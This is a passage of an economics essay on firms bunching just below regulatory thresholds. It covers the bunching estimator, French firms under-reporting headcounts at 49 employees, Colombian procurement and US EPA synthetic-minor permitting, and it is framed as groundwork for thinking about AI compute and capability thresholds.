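# Firms bunching below regulatory thresholds, and what it implies for AI thresholds

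## What bunching is and how economists measure it

Bunching is an unusual concentration of firms, products or people just on the favourable side of a regulatory threshold. A regulatory threshold is a value of some measured quantity at which an extra legal duty, cost or ban begins. Governments use such thresholds to decide which companies need an auditor, which purchases must go to open tender and which factories need a permit. Some AI laws and company policies now impose duties that begin at a given amount of training computation or level of dangerous ability. Anyone who would otherwise be slightly over a threshold has a reason to stay just below it.

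Economists learned to measure bunching on tax records, because tax offices hold exact figures for very many people and tax schedules contain many thresholds. Kleven (2016) noted in *Bunching*, a review of the method, that researchers were starting to apply it well beyond tax.

### Notches and kinks

Jerusalem's municipal property tax is a simple example. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives the 2010 rates for one zone of the city. A household in a flat of up to 120 square metres paid 40.68 shekels per square metre a year. A household in a larger flat paid 54.70 shekels on every square metre, including the first 120. Going just over 120 square metres therefore raised the yearly bill from about 4,882 shekels to about 6,564, for almost no extra space.

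Economists call a jump in the total cost a notch. If the city had instead charged the higher rate only on the metres beyond 120, a household with 121 square metres would have paid 14 shekels more than at the lower rate. The total would not have jumped anywhere. Only the price of each further metre would have changed, which economists call a kink. Graduated income taxes consist mostly of kinks. Regulation that starts at a certain firm size usually creates a notch, because a firm either has to hire an auditor or doesn't.

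The difference matters because a notch leaves a gap just above the threshold. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied Pakistan, where the income tax charged one rate on a person's whole income and the rate rose at each bracket. Suppose, with made-up rates, that the tax is 5 percent on incomes up to 300,000 rupees and 7.5 percent of the whole income above that. Someone who earns 300,000 keeps 285,000, while someone who works more and earns 305,000 keeps only about 282,000. The same problem affects every income between 300,000 and about 308,000, so nobody who knew the schedule and could adjust freely would choose to earn an amount in that range.

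The gap extends further up than that. A person on 312,000 keeps 288,600, which is 3,600 more than at the line for 12,000 rupees' worth of extra work, and many people would rather have the time. The gap ends at the income where a person is indifferent between staying there and dropping to the line. Everybody who would have landed in between bunches at the line. With a kink, each extra rupee earned above the line still raises take-home pay, but by less than it does below the line. People who would have been slightly over stop at the line, people further up reduce their earnings a little, and the distribution has no gap.

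Real data rarely show an empty hole just above the line. In the range where moving down to the line would have given people both more money and more leisure, Kleven and Waseem found that 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed and about 90 percent of wage earners stayed put. They attribute this to frictions such as inattention, ignorance of the schedule and difficulty changing jobs or hours. Taxpayers who had filed before made the mistake less often. They estimate that without frictions, bunching would have been two to five times larger among the self-employed and ten times larger among wage earners. A modest spike can therefore grow as people learn where the line is.

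In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose between the notched schedule and a kinked one, which in effect replaced each notch with two kinks. The bunching at the old notches vanished, and any bunching at the new kinks was small and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### The estimate, step by step

The method goes back to Saez's *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010), which applied it to kinks in the US income tax. Kleven and Waseem extended it to notches in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013).

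Researchers cannot observe the same economy without the threshold, so they estimate how firms or products would be distributed if it did not exist. This estimate is called the counterfactual distribution.

1. Sort the cases into narrow bins by the measured quantity, and count the cases in each bin. Write n for the observed count.
2. Mark off a range around the threshold that is wide enough to hold both the spike and the gap.
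3. Fit a smooth curve to the bins outside that range only, and extend it across the range. The curve is normally a polynomial, c = β₀ + β₁z + β₂z² + … + βₚzᵖ, where z is the position of the bin and c the fitted count.
4. Subtract one count from the other, bin by bin.

Three numbers come out of the subtraction:

- Excess mass: B = the sum of (n − c) over the marked-off bins below the line.
- Missing mass: M = the sum of (c − n) over the marked-off bins above the line.
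- Relative excess: b = B divided by the average fitted count per bin below the line.

B is the number of excess cases, and b is B divided by the number of cases a bin would hold without bunching. This makes b useful for comparing countries of different sizes, but its value depends on the bin width the researcher chose.

If every firm in the spike came from the gap and none disappeared, the excess mass in the spike (B) must equal the missing mass in the gap (M). Slemrod credits Kleven and Waseem with applying this constraint. The far end of the gap is harder to see than the spike, so the researcher moves the upper edge of the marked-off range until B equals M. This equality is an assumption about firms' behaviour, and it can fail in either direction. Firms that close because of the rule disappear from above the line without appearing below it, so M exceeds B. A large firm that splits into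 three small ones adds three firms below the line and removes only one above it, so B exceeds M.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Imagine a country where some duty starts at 50 employees, and where the fitted curve happens to be flat at 100 firms per bin. (Real firm-size distributions slope downwards.)

| Employees | Fitted count | Observed count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 100 | 130 | +30 |
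| 49 | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| 50 to 55, each | 100 | 85 | −15 |

The excess mass below the threshold is 30 + 60 = 90 firms. The missing mass is also 90 firms, 15 from each of six bins. Dividing the excess mass by the 100 firms in an ordinary bin gives b = 0.9. The pile at 49 follows a well-known pattern under French labour law.

### A very large spike and a missing one

Bunching is far larger in Colombian public purchasing. A public body there may use a quick procedure, with a five-day invitation and award to the lowest price, if its own estimate of the purchase's value is at or below a small-purchase threshold. *Discretion at the Margin*, a working paper by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), uses the country's complete procurement records. For 2015 to 2026, it finds 49,631 more purchasing processes just below that threshold than the fitted curve predicts. This excess is 86 percent of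 all processes within five percent below the threshold. With bins one percent of the threshold wide, b is 30.8.

This estimate of b is less reliable than it looks. Changing the polynomial and the marked-off range moved B between roughly 42,000 and 59,000, but it moved b between 14 and 54, because calculating b means dividing by a fitted count that is small and uncertain. The paper's preferred measure is therefore B.

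The missing mass, meaning the shortfall of purchases above the threshold, is only 3,536 processes within four percent of the threshold, far smaller than the excess below it (B). Even measured up to one and a half times the threshold, with a different counterfactual, the shortfall is only 31 percent of the excess. Most of the excess therefore can't be purchases that officials trimmed from slightly above the limit. The remaining explanations are that officials split large purchases into several small ones, or moved purchases in from other procedures because the quick one takes less work. A search for similar purchases by the same body within 45 days found only a little splitting. The paper leaves much of the rest unexplained.

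From 2011, Norway let small companies drop their auditor if they had revenue of at most 5 million kroner, a balance sheet of at most 20 million and at most ten employees. *Adults in the room?* (Lyngstadås and Mauritzen, 2023) studies how auditors affect dividends, using a method that would not have worked if firms were deliberately staying under the limit. Its histograms of revenue for 2,866 firms before and after the change show no bunching below 5 million.

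A likely reason is that the audit duty was cheap. The paper cites estimates that put the cost of an audit, or the saving from dropping it, at about 14,000 to 20,000 kroner a year, at most 0.4 percent of revenue at the threshold. Judging by the sample sizes, more eligible firms kept their auditor than dropped it, and a company that would pay for an audit anyway has no reason to turn away customers to avoid one. The null result is weak, however, because the authors judged the histograms by eye, fitted no counterfactual, and left out every firm that was not active throughout 2005 to 2015. They also cite other researchers who found firms managing their reported size to escape disclosure or audit.

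Bunching can also be absent because outsiders don't know where the threshold is. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025) applied nearly the same estimator to transactions at a Danish bank that flags payments above secret limits. They found no excess of transactions below the limits, which is consistent with money launderers not knowing them.

### What the estimate leaves open

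A spike in reported figures can reflect a real response, where a firm changes the thing that the authority measures, for example by hiring fewer people, or a reporting response, where the firm changes only the reported figure or the way of measuring. The bunching estimator can't distinguish between the two. Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed, whose income the tax office has trouble checking. He showed that a simple model of tax evasion could account for it. To separate the two responses, a researcher needs a second measurement that the taxpayer does not control. Kleven and Waseem had one for Pakistani wage earners, whose employers report wages independently. By comparing the two records, they attributed about two-thirds of the response to real changes.

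A spike at a threshold may have causes other than the threshold itself. Thresholds are often set at round numbers, which people also tend to report. Almost 60 percent of self-employed Pakistanis reported an income in whole thousands, and every notch in the tax schedule was at a round number, so part of each spike would have been there without any tax. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this by measuring the spikes at similar round numbers where the tax did not change. Another rule may also begin at the same value, in which case bunching there doesn't show which of the two rules firms are avoiding. Lyngstadås and Mauritzen point out that in some countries the audit limits coincide with the limits for other policies, though to their knowledge not in Norway.

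The best way to distinguish bunching from a preference for round numbers is to study a threshold that moves. Colombia's procurement limit depends on the public body's budget and the minimum wage, so its value in pesos changes every January while the round numbers stay the same. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that the spike moved with the limit, and that there was no excess when they tested the previous year's limit instead. Procedures with no value limit still showed small spikes, and they conclude that round numbers and habit could explain roughly a tenth of the main result. Chile provides a cleaner test because it abolished one of its procurement cutoffs in 2024. They found no bunching at that cutoff in the 2025 and 2026 data.

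The fitted curve is a guess at a distribution nobody has observed. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) gives an example in which the polynomial matches the data outside the excluded range perfectly but still gets both the excess mass and the counterfactual wrong. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) covers a related problem, which is that even complete data on everyone's income at a kink can't show how strongly people respond to a tax rate unless the researcher assumes something about the shape the distribution would have had there without the kink. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, adds that the standard method gives wrong results when this year's figure depends on last year's or when cases drop out of the data, and that it overstated bunching among charities. These problems don't cast doubt on a spike as steep as the Colombian one, but they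 are a serious concern for small excesses, where the estimate depends on the exact shape of the curve.

All of these corrections require many observations. In simulations by Jensen and colleagues, their estimator could detect manipulation of 0.1 percent of transactions when there were 250,000 of them. With 50,000, it missed manipulation at that rate but caught it at 0.5 percent. A curve fitted to a few dozen firms means very little, and even fewer companies train the most capable AI models. Evidence about those companies has to come from documents, technical measurements and inspection of individual cases.

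### Five ways to end up below a line

*Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) summarises earlier research that found firms near size thresholds changing their actual revenue, their reported revenue and their organisational form. Across regulation more broadly, it helps to distinguish five responses, because they can all produce the same histogram but differ a good deal in how they affect what the rule regulates.

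The purest real response is for a firm to shrink by hiring fewer people, storing less of a chemical or selling less. A subtler one is to drop only the feature that the rule measures. Slemrod recounts that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows instead of panels and upholstered seats in the back soon came on the market.

People can also avoid a threshold by splitting what it measures. Slemrod recounts, as an anecdote, that some people in Jerusalem bought two adjoining flats of under 120 square metres each and knocked down the wall between them. In the United States, where banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, money launderers broke large deposits into smaller ones, which Congress made a crime in 1986. Splitting leaves the total unchanged, so it defeats any rule that does not add the parts back together.

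Most thresholds apply at a particular moment, so a third option is to change the timing. In the two weeks before Colombia's four-month pre-election ban on direct contracting, officials signed about three times as many direct contracts as in the same weeks of other years. Under Colombian law, thresholds also apply to a contract's value at award, and the parties can increase that value by up to half afterwards. Of the procurement processes bunched below the higher threshold, where open tenders begin, 46 percent later ended up above it. When a firm lowers a quantity for the reporting date and lets it rise again afterwards, this is usually called window dressing.

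Choosing how to measure is a less visible way to stay below a threshold. Norway's limit of ten employees refers to full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one, whereas a headcount would include both. Both counts are correct, and if a rule leaves the choice to the firm, it can use whichever gives the lower figure. Firms have the most freedom under self-assessment, where they produce the figure or judgement that decides whether the rule applies to them. The Colombian purchasing bodies are in that position each time they estimate a value.

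Finally, a firm can misreport, leaving the quantity unchanged and following the prescribed method but reporting the wrong number. How often this happens depends largely on whether anyone else has the true figure. In Pakistan, employers report wage earners' pay, but the self-employed have no such check and face few audits. The self-employed bunched more, though Kleven and Waseem attribute most of that difference to frictions.

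Slemrod has proposed that people respond to tax most readily by changing the timing of what they do, then through accounting and avoidance, and least through real behaviour such as work and saving. He thinks much of the evidence fits this ranking, but concedes that nobody has yet explained it satisfactorily. If it also holds for regulated firms, a spike below a regulatory threshold is more likely to come from how firms handle dates and definitions than from smaller factories.

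## French firms that report 49 employees

In French tax returns, unusually many companies report 48 or 49 employees, and the number of companies drops at 50. Economists disagree about what these firms did. Some think they stopped hiring, which would be a real response. Others think many of them hired as usual but reported fewer employees, which would be a reporting response. The estimated cost of the rules that apply from 50 employees and the choice of remedy both depend on the answer.

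### What began at 50

*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) describes the duties, which changed little between 2000 and 2015. A firm whose legal headcount reached 50 had to hold elections for a works council, which represented the staff. The employer had to inform the council before steps such as mass redundancies, and the council could order an audit of the company's accounts. The council also received a room, a budget of 0.2 percent of the payroll and 20 paid hours a month for each of its three elected members. The firm had to set up a health and safety committee. If it planned ten or more redundancies for economic reasons, it also had to draw up a plan to save jobs.

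It also had to share its profits. If employer and staff reached no agreement on how, each employee was due a bonus of

W × (B − 0.05C) / 2V

where W is the employee's wage, B the firm's net profit, C its equity and V its value added. A firm paid nothing unless its profit exceeded 5 percent of its equity. In an invented firm with €200,000 of profit, €1 million of equity and €2 million of value added, someone earning €24,000 would get €900.

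The labour code defined the legal headcount, which was hard to work out. It excluded apprentices and temporary staff replacing absent employees. Firms reported a different, simpler number on their tax returns.

| | Legal headcount | Tax-return headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time permanent employee | 1 | 1 |
| Part-time employee | contract hours divided by full-time hours | 1 |
| Agency worker | share of the past 12 months spent at the firm | 0 |
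| Timing | month by month | average of the last day of each quarter |

A firm needed a works council once its legal headcount had been 50 or more in any 12 of the past 36 months, and it then had a year to hold the election. The profit-sharing requirement applied after only six months at that headcount in one financial year.

The employee count on the tax return triggered far fewer legal duties. Firms that reported more than 50 employees had to file fuller annual accounts and, if their sales or balance sheet were also large enough, hire an external auditor. A firm that reported exactly 50 had neither duty, so avoiding them can't explain the peak at 49.

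### The case that firms stop growing

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen interpreted the peak as a real response in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2012, revised 2016). They had tax returns for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, and based their main estimates on about 41,000 manufacturing firms with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000.

Their model builds on a theory by the economist Robert Lucas, in which managers differ in ability and the better ones run larger firms. A manager of ability α who employs n people at wage w makes a profit of

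- αn^θ − wn, if n is 49 or less
- αn^θ − τwn − F, if n is 50 or more

Here θ is below 1, so each extra employee adds less output than the one before. The rules act like a tax that multiplies the cost of every employee by τ and adds a fixed cost F. Managers whose firms would otherwise be slightly above the threshold stay at 49 employees, because the extra output would not cover the extra cost. The most able managers grow past the threshold and pay the extra cost, but hire fewer people than they would without the rules. Since firms demand less labour overall, wages fall, and firms far below the threshold can afford to expand.

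Most of the estimate comes from the large firms, and little of it from the peak. In many countries firm sizes follow a power law: the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^−β, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If every firm above 50 is smaller than it would otherwise have been, the line continues past 50 at the same slope but lower down, by a factor

T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

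Garicano and colleagues estimated β at 1.8 and took θ = 0.8 from earlier research, which makes the exponent −4. They found about 9 percent fewer firms of each size above the threshold than the lower part of the distribution predicts. This corresponds to a τ of 1.023, or a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The estimated tax depends heavily on θ, and would be 5.9 percent if θ were 0.5 and 0.7 percent if θ were 0.9.

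The peak at 49 is too small for a tax of 2.3 percent. To fit both features, the estimate sets the fixed cost F at minus 94 percent of one worker's annual wage, as if crossing the threshold also saved the firm money. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the compulsory paperwork may help firms organise their staff better. Firm sizes may also depart from a straight line for reasons unrelated to regulation, in which case part of the 2.3 percent isn't a cost of the rules.

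The national cost depends mostly on how freely wages can fall. If they can fall freely, they drop by 1.8 percent, which offsets most of the tax for large firms, and lost output is only 0.02 percent of GDP. The total loss is then 1.3 percent of GDP, almost all of it what firms spend on complying. Garicano and colleagues lean towards counting all of that spending as waste, because pay is no lower above the threshold, and they would expect it to be lower if workers valued the extra protection.

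If the minimum wage and strong unions stop wages from falling far enough, large firms shed workers whom small firms do not hire. The loss then rises to 3.4 percent of GDP, and about 140,000 jobs disappear. This main case assumes that wages fall 70 percent as much as they would in a free market. The authors chose that value so that the model would reproduce the gap in structural unemployment between France and the United States, which in effect attributes the gap to the rules that apply at 50 employees. Two other methods gave values of 67 and 62 percent.

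### Headcounts rebuilt from payroll records

French employers also file a yearly record for each employee with the social security system, giving the start and end dates of the job, the hours and the pay. These records determine pensions and other benefits, and certified payroll software produces them. Askenazy and colleagues used the records for 2002 to 2015 to compute each firm's headcount as the tax return defines it, which is the number of staff present on the last day of each quarter, averaged over the year and rounded down. The peak at 49 disappears in these figures. It is also absent from a second measure, in full-time equivalents, that comes as close to the legal headcount as the records allow.

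They then compared the two numbers firm by firm. Even far from the threshold, only 10 to 20 percent of firms reported exactly the rebuilt number. About half reported fewer employees, often one or two fewer. Askenazy and colleagues think many firms lose track of past quarters or leave out groups such as trainees. Near the threshold, the share that under-reported rose from about 50 to 70 percent.

The size of the errors is better evidence of deliberate misreporting than their frequency. The share of firms that left out exactly one employee jumps among firms with 50, the share that left out exactly two jumps among firms with 51, and so on, with the false figure always 49. The jumps get smaller as the gap widens, but they remain visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. Honest mistakes would not be so much more common whenever they produce 49.

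Askenazy and colleagues used official reports of works council elections to check whether compliance with the duties was linked to a firm's declared or actual headcount. Among single-site firms, the share with a works council in the following year jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent at 50 declared employees, but did not jump at 50 actual full-time equivalents, where the legal duty began. More than half of the firms with around 70 actual employees had filed no election report. The pattern was the same for profit sharing.

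They conclude that the declared headcount determines in practice whether a firm sets up a council. The causation could partly run the other way. A firm that already has a council gains little from reporting 49 employees, and its council can hire an accountant to check the headcount, so the firm is more likely to report honestly. Either way, compliance was poor. Firms just above the legal threshold were no more likely to have a council than firms just below it.

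### Whether the payroll records are just noisy

Another possible explanation for the missing peak is that the tax returns are right and many firms really do stop at 49, but errors in the payroll records scatter them over neighbouring sizes.

Askenazy and colleagues tested whether the declared figure could be true and the rebuilt one merely noisy. If so, the average difference between them should change smoothly as declared size rises, but it jumps at 49. Noise could also turn a true 49 into 50, which would look like under-reporting by one, or into 48, which would look like over-reporting by one, so both kinds of apparent error should have a peak. The data show peaks only for under-reporting. They also simulated various distributions with a real peak at 49 and random error, and could not reproduce the steps.

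This rules out random error fairly convincingly. Systematic differences in counting, such as managers who never count trainees, probably explain much of the under-reporting far from the threshold, but they can't explain why it increases at 50 employees.

### Why a false figure was safe

The headcount on the tax return generally had no effect on the tax a firm owed. INSEE, the French statistics office, wrote in its methodological guide that the tax administration did not check the figure because it generally did not use it. A local business tax introduced in 2010 did use a headcount, but the fine for an error was only €200 per missing worker. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that false social security records expose an employer to heavy fines. A firm with 53 workers could therefore declare all of them to social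 security and write 49 on its tax return at almost no risk.

Labour inspectors had the power to see a firm's full records but concentrated on undeclared work, pay and safety. Askenazy and colleagues went through thousands of pages of the inspectorate's reports to the International Labour Organization and found no sign that inspectors checked company size.

Employees and trade unions had a strong interest in the correct headcount but could not calculate it. Staff representatives could see the personnel register, but it did not give the hours of part-time workers. Only an accountant appointed by the works council could obtain everything, so workers without a council could not get the data to prove that they were entitled to one. They could easily find the firm's size class on free websites. This came from the accounts that firms file with the commercial courts, which repeat the headcount on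 the tax return. Since August 2016, firms that declare fewer than 50 employees have been able to keep those accounts private.

One lawsuit shows how much work it took to prove that a firm had reached 50 employees. The firm refused to share its profits for 2005, saying it had fewer than 50 employees. It later grew and got a works council, which hired an auditor in 2009 to recheck the figures. The council's auditor counted 50.31 employees for November 2004, 50.00 for January 2005 and 50.14 for March 2005. The employer's auditor counted 49.98, 49.67 and 49.33 for the same months. France's highest civil court accepted the works council's figures in June 2017, more than twelve years after those months.

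### What survives of the estimated cost

Garicano and colleagues thought misreporting was unlikely because it could bring fines and prison sentences, there were 2,190 state inspectors (about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees), and workers with contracts and pension rights are difficult to hide. These are good reasons to doubt that firms hid workers from the state, but they don't apply to a firm that declares every worker to social security and understates only the total on another form.

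They also argued that firms had no reason to falsify their investment, yet investment per worker spikes near 50 employees. Accurate investment figures divided by an understated headcount would produce such a spike. A firm with 53 employees that reports 49 appears to invest 8 percent more per head than it does. Understated headcounts could also explain the bump in productivity that Garicano and colleagues found just under the threshold. When Askenazy and colleagues measured labour in full-time equivalents from the payroll records, they found no difference in productivity between firms on either side of the threshold.

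The best evidence for the original estimate is Garicano and colleagues' check in social security data for 2002. They estimated the tax at 2.0 percent with the tax-return headcount, 2.1 percent with a social security headcount on 31 December, and 2.2 percent with INSEE's full-time equivalents. The peak was weaker in the social security data, but the estimated tax barely changed because it comes from the lower line above 50. Many firms may therefore have falsely reported 49 employees while the rules still made large firms somewhat smaller. Askenazy and colleagues judged their rebuilt distributions by eye between 30 and 70 employees, where a gradual shortfall of 9 percent would be hard to see.

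The check is limited because INSEE's measure left out almost a quarter of jobs and the 2.2 percent estimate is only twice its standard error. The estimate still depends on the assumption that firm sizes would follow a straight line if there were no rules.

Askenazy and colleagues accept that the rules cost firms money. Firms that declare 40 to 49 employees make about €6,400 in profit per employee, against about €5,300 for firms that declare more, a difference of about €55,000 for a firm of 50. They attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit sharing, in equal parts, after allowing for the many firms that do not comply. If so, much of the lost profit would go from owners to staff, whereas Garicano and colleagues tend to count the cost of compliance as waste.

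Askenazy and colleagues seem to make an error in putting the works council's budget at about €29,000 a year. Fifty employees at roughly €29,000 each cost €1.45 million, and 0.2 percent of that is €2,900. Even at 0.3 percent, the rate that Garicano and colleagues give, the budget would be under €4,400. With the lower budget, the two duties explain about €30,000 of the €55,000, which leaves more of the gap unexplained than the paper suggests.

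### Whether the firms really stayed small

Garicano and colleagues found that 12 percent of firms with 49 employees reported 49 again the next year, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52. They took this as a sign that firms were reluctant to grow. Askenazy and colleagues found the same lack of growth in the declared headcounts, but the reconstructed headcounts of firms declaring 49 grew about as fast as those of firms that declared more.

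They also followed firms with a rebuilt headcount of 50 to 54 for up to a decade before and after, and compared those that declared fewer than 50 with the rest. The under-reporting firms had been much smaller and had grown faster beforehand, so many were probably reaching the threshold for the first time. Afterwards the two groups grew at similar rates, and ten years later the under-reporters were almost as likely as the others to be over the threshold, in both the payroll records and their own declarations. This shows that under-reporting was mostly temporary, but the groups were too different to begin with for the comparison to show that it did no harm to growth.

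The threshold may also have a small effect on actual hiring. Askenazy and colleagues see a sign of this in the rebuilt headcounts, which vary a little less from year to year at firms just under the line than at firms just over it.

Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen argued in 2021 that firms near the 50-employee threshold avoid innovations that might make them grow. Askenazy and colleagues note that this work takes firm size only from tax returns, so some of the firms it places at 49 really had 55 or 60 employees. Mixing firms that had already grown with firms that were holding back makes the effect harder to measure. It does not refute the argument, since a false headcount gives a firm no obvious reason to innovate less.

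### Delaying the duties or checking the figure

If the firms at 49 have really stopped hiring, the remedy is to cut the duties that begin at 50 employees or phase them in. If they are underreporting their headcount, cutting the duties would mostly reduce what honest firms owe their staff, and the direct remedy is to check the reported headcount. Askenazy and colleagues point out that labour inspectors could use social security records to find non-compliant firms, as the researchers did themselves, but had not done so.

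The PACTE law of May 2019, a broad French law on company growth, made it less costly for firms to cross a headcount threshold by delaying the effect of crossing it. According to Askenazy and colleagues, supporters of this change relied on cost estimates like that of Garicano and colleagues, which amounts to €92 billion a year at 2019 prices.

Delaying the duties lowers the cost of growing but does not remove it. If the duties cost a firm the same amount every year and the firm discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, a five-year delay would remove about 38 percent of their total present cost. A firm that had stopped at 49 employees only because of the duties would still have a reason to stop there, though a weaker one.

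A long enough delay removes the duties for a firm that reaches 50 employees only during a busy period. It also gives honest firms a legal version of the few years' grace that under-reporting firms had been taking. But it doesn't help the staff of a firm that keeps reporting 49, because the delay never starts if the firm doesn't admit to reaching 50.

When a rule has a waiting period, firms can also manipulate how many months they spend at or above the threshold. Under the old rule, a firm could have avoided a works council by letting its legal headcount reach 50 in no more than 11 months of any three years. Askenazy and colleagues looked for firms that stopped at 11 months and found no bunching there. Perhaps firms saw no need to manage the count because almost nobody outside could calculate it.

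## Factories, cities and carmakers at pollution limits

A French firm could in principle count its employees exactly, but a factory has to estimate its emissions from the fuel it burns and the hours it runs, or measure them with instruments. Environmental agencies often leave both tasks to the polluter.

### Permits that keep a plant below the line

Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant is a "major source" if it emits, or could emit, at least 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant such as carbon monoxide. This threshold is lower in places where the air is already bad. For hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, the threshold is 10 tons a year of any one or 25 tons of all combined. A major source needs an operating permit with detailed monitoring and reporting, and a new one may also have to install the best control equipment available.

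The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts from the most a plant's equipment could release, so a boiler that runs only in winter counts as if it ran all year. A plant can lower this figure by accepting an enforceable restriction in its permit, for example on its hours, its output or the use of control equipment. If the restriction brings the figure below the threshold, the plant becomes a "synthetic minor source". *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2021) gives the example of a new facility that could emit 150 tons a year and accepts restrictions that limit it to 95.

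Plants can lawfully avoid being classed as major sources of pollution by accepting a cap on their emissions or operations, and this is very common. In 2019 the EPA's database listed 27,498 of these plants, called synthetic minor sources, and 12,282 major sources. Many of the capped plants may not have cut any pollution to qualify. For example, a factory that never ran at night can promise not to without changing how it operates.

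### Caps that inspectors can't check

A cap reduces pollution only if someone can tell when the plant exceeds it. Under EPA guidance, a limit should therefore be technically accurate, cover a time period short enough to check, and come with a stated method for determining compliance. The EPA's Inspector General reviewed 30 permits, containing 523 limits, for 16 natural gas sites in Colorado and Oklahoma, and found that 23 of the permits fell short of the guidance in some way.

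| Problem | Limits affected |
|---|---|
| No adequate evidence for the figures behind the limit | 96 of 523 |
| Too little monitoring to show that control equipment worked as assumed | 55 of 523 |
| Time period not in line with the guidance | 25 of 523 |
| No method given for determining compliance | 26 of 230 (Oklahoma only) |

Many of these sites depend on a burner that destroys waste gas. One site would release 1,127 tons of volatile organic compounds a year without a burner. Its permit assumed that the burner destroys 95 percent, which leaves 56 tons and makes the site a minor source. To stay under 100 tons, the burner has to destroy at least 91.2 percent. In an earlier EPA study of eight sites, one burner destroyed only 60 percent. At that rate, this site would release about 450 tons. Most permits for such burners required the operator to check that the pilot light was on and to look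 for smoke, but neither check measures the percentage destroyed.

Colorado officials replied that tests by the companies show burners reaching 95 percent most of the time. The EPA's air office argued that engineers understand combustion well and that existing federal rules already require suitable checks. These points are reasonable for a typical burner, but some permits leave very little margin. The Inspector General calculated that one site, with four burners and permitted emissions of 95 tons, would become a major source if one burner dropped to 60 percent for about six days.

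When a permit doesn't specify how to calculate emissions, a plant whose usual method puts it above the limit can switch to one that gives a lower figure, and nothing in the permit forbids this.

Plants can exceed a pollution cap without anyone lying, as some wood pellet mills did. Many mills had permits that simply required them to emit less than 249 tons of volatile organic compounds a year, just under the 250-ton threshold for new plants in areas with clean air. A US court had found in 1988 that such blanket limits are not enforceable in practice. In 2018 the Environmental Integrity Project, a non-profit, examined 21 mills and found that seven released more than their permits allowed, according to the Inspector General. The mills had relied on wrong estimates, and many units emitted far more than the industry or the states had expected.

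The Inspector General chose an industry with high emissions and two states with many such sites, so the proportions don't describe synthetic minor sources in general. State inspectors had fully evaluated all 16 sites between 2015 and 2020. The weakness was in the permits, which no EPA office routinely reviewed.

Citizens can supply some of the missing scrutiny by commenting on draft permits and suing over violations. When the Inspector General looked, Oklahoma offered no comment period for individual synthetic minor permits, though it was about to introduce one. In July 2026 the EPA proposed letting state and local agencies decide how much public participation minor-source permits need, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes to Revise Public Participation Rules for Minor Air Quality Decisions*. ALL4's *Proposed Revisions to Minor New Source Review Public Participation Requirements*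 reports that the proposal also covers synthetic minor sources.

### Watching the plants above 80 percent

The EPA has a separate inspection class, called SM-80s, for synthetic minor sources that emit, or could emit, between 80 and 100 percent of a major-source threshold. Hindin (2016) explains in *Issuance of the Clean Air Act Stationary Source Compliance Monitoring Strategy* that the class exists because plants close to the threshold should get periodic checks, and inspectors with limited time should concentrate on the plants that matter most. The strategy recommends a full evaluation at least once every five years. A plant belongs to the class if its permit lets it emit 80 percent or more of the threshold, even if it emits much less.

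This approach treats closeness to the threshold as a reason for attention, without assuming that the plant has done anything wrong. It suits the burner problem because a plant with a cap of 95 tons becomes a major source after a small equipment failure, while a plant capped at 40 tons would need a very large one. The class has its own lower limit, so a plant can avoid the extra inspections by asking for a cap of 79 tons. But it then gives up about a fifth of what the threshold allows, which leaves room for errors.

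The strategy is only guidance, so agencies can ignore it. A second audit, *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies ...* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2024), found that neither Texas nor the air district for the Los Angeles region identified such plants. Texas officials pointed out that no law required them to. The auditors found 18 plants in Texas that appeared to belong to the class, and inspectors had not visited 11 of them between 2017 and 2022. They found 109 in the California district, which had not visited 27 of them between 2016 and 2021. The EPA never confirmed whether these plants belonged to the class, despite the auditors' repeated requests.

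### Plants that drop back below the line

A 1995 EPA policy known as "once in, always in" long kept plants classed as major sources of hazardous pollutants even if they later cut their emissions below the threshold. The policy was meant to keep toxic emissions as low as possible (Michigan Public, 2025).

Suppose a plant emits 40 tons of a solvent and the standard for major sources requires it to remove 95 percent, leaving 2 tons. If the plant can leave the class by accepting a cap of 9 tons, it may run its pollution controls less and release more than four times as much. Supporters of repeal were thinking of plants that emit, say, 12 tons and would cut to 9 to avoid the stricter rules. One supporter told the House of Representatives that a route out would encourage plants to cut emissions (Congressional Record, 2025). Both responses are plausible, and the net effect on emissions depends on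 how many plants of each type there are.

The EPA's *Congressional Review Act Revocation of 2024 Review of Final Rule Reclassification* (2025) describes repeated changes to the policy. The agency withdrew the 1995 policy in January 2018, and a 2020 rule let major sources reclassify at any time after taking steps to limit their emissions. In 2024 the EPA required certain sources of seven toxic pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things to keep meeting the strict standards even if they reclassified. Congress overturned this requirement in 2025, which the EPA estimates saves industry $65.5 million a year.

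The EPA published the restored 2020 text on 2 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources under the Clean Air Act*. A plant may now stop being classed as a major source whenever it limits its emissions to below the thresholds. It must notify the EPA, which makes the notice public.

### Chinese power plants that measured themselves

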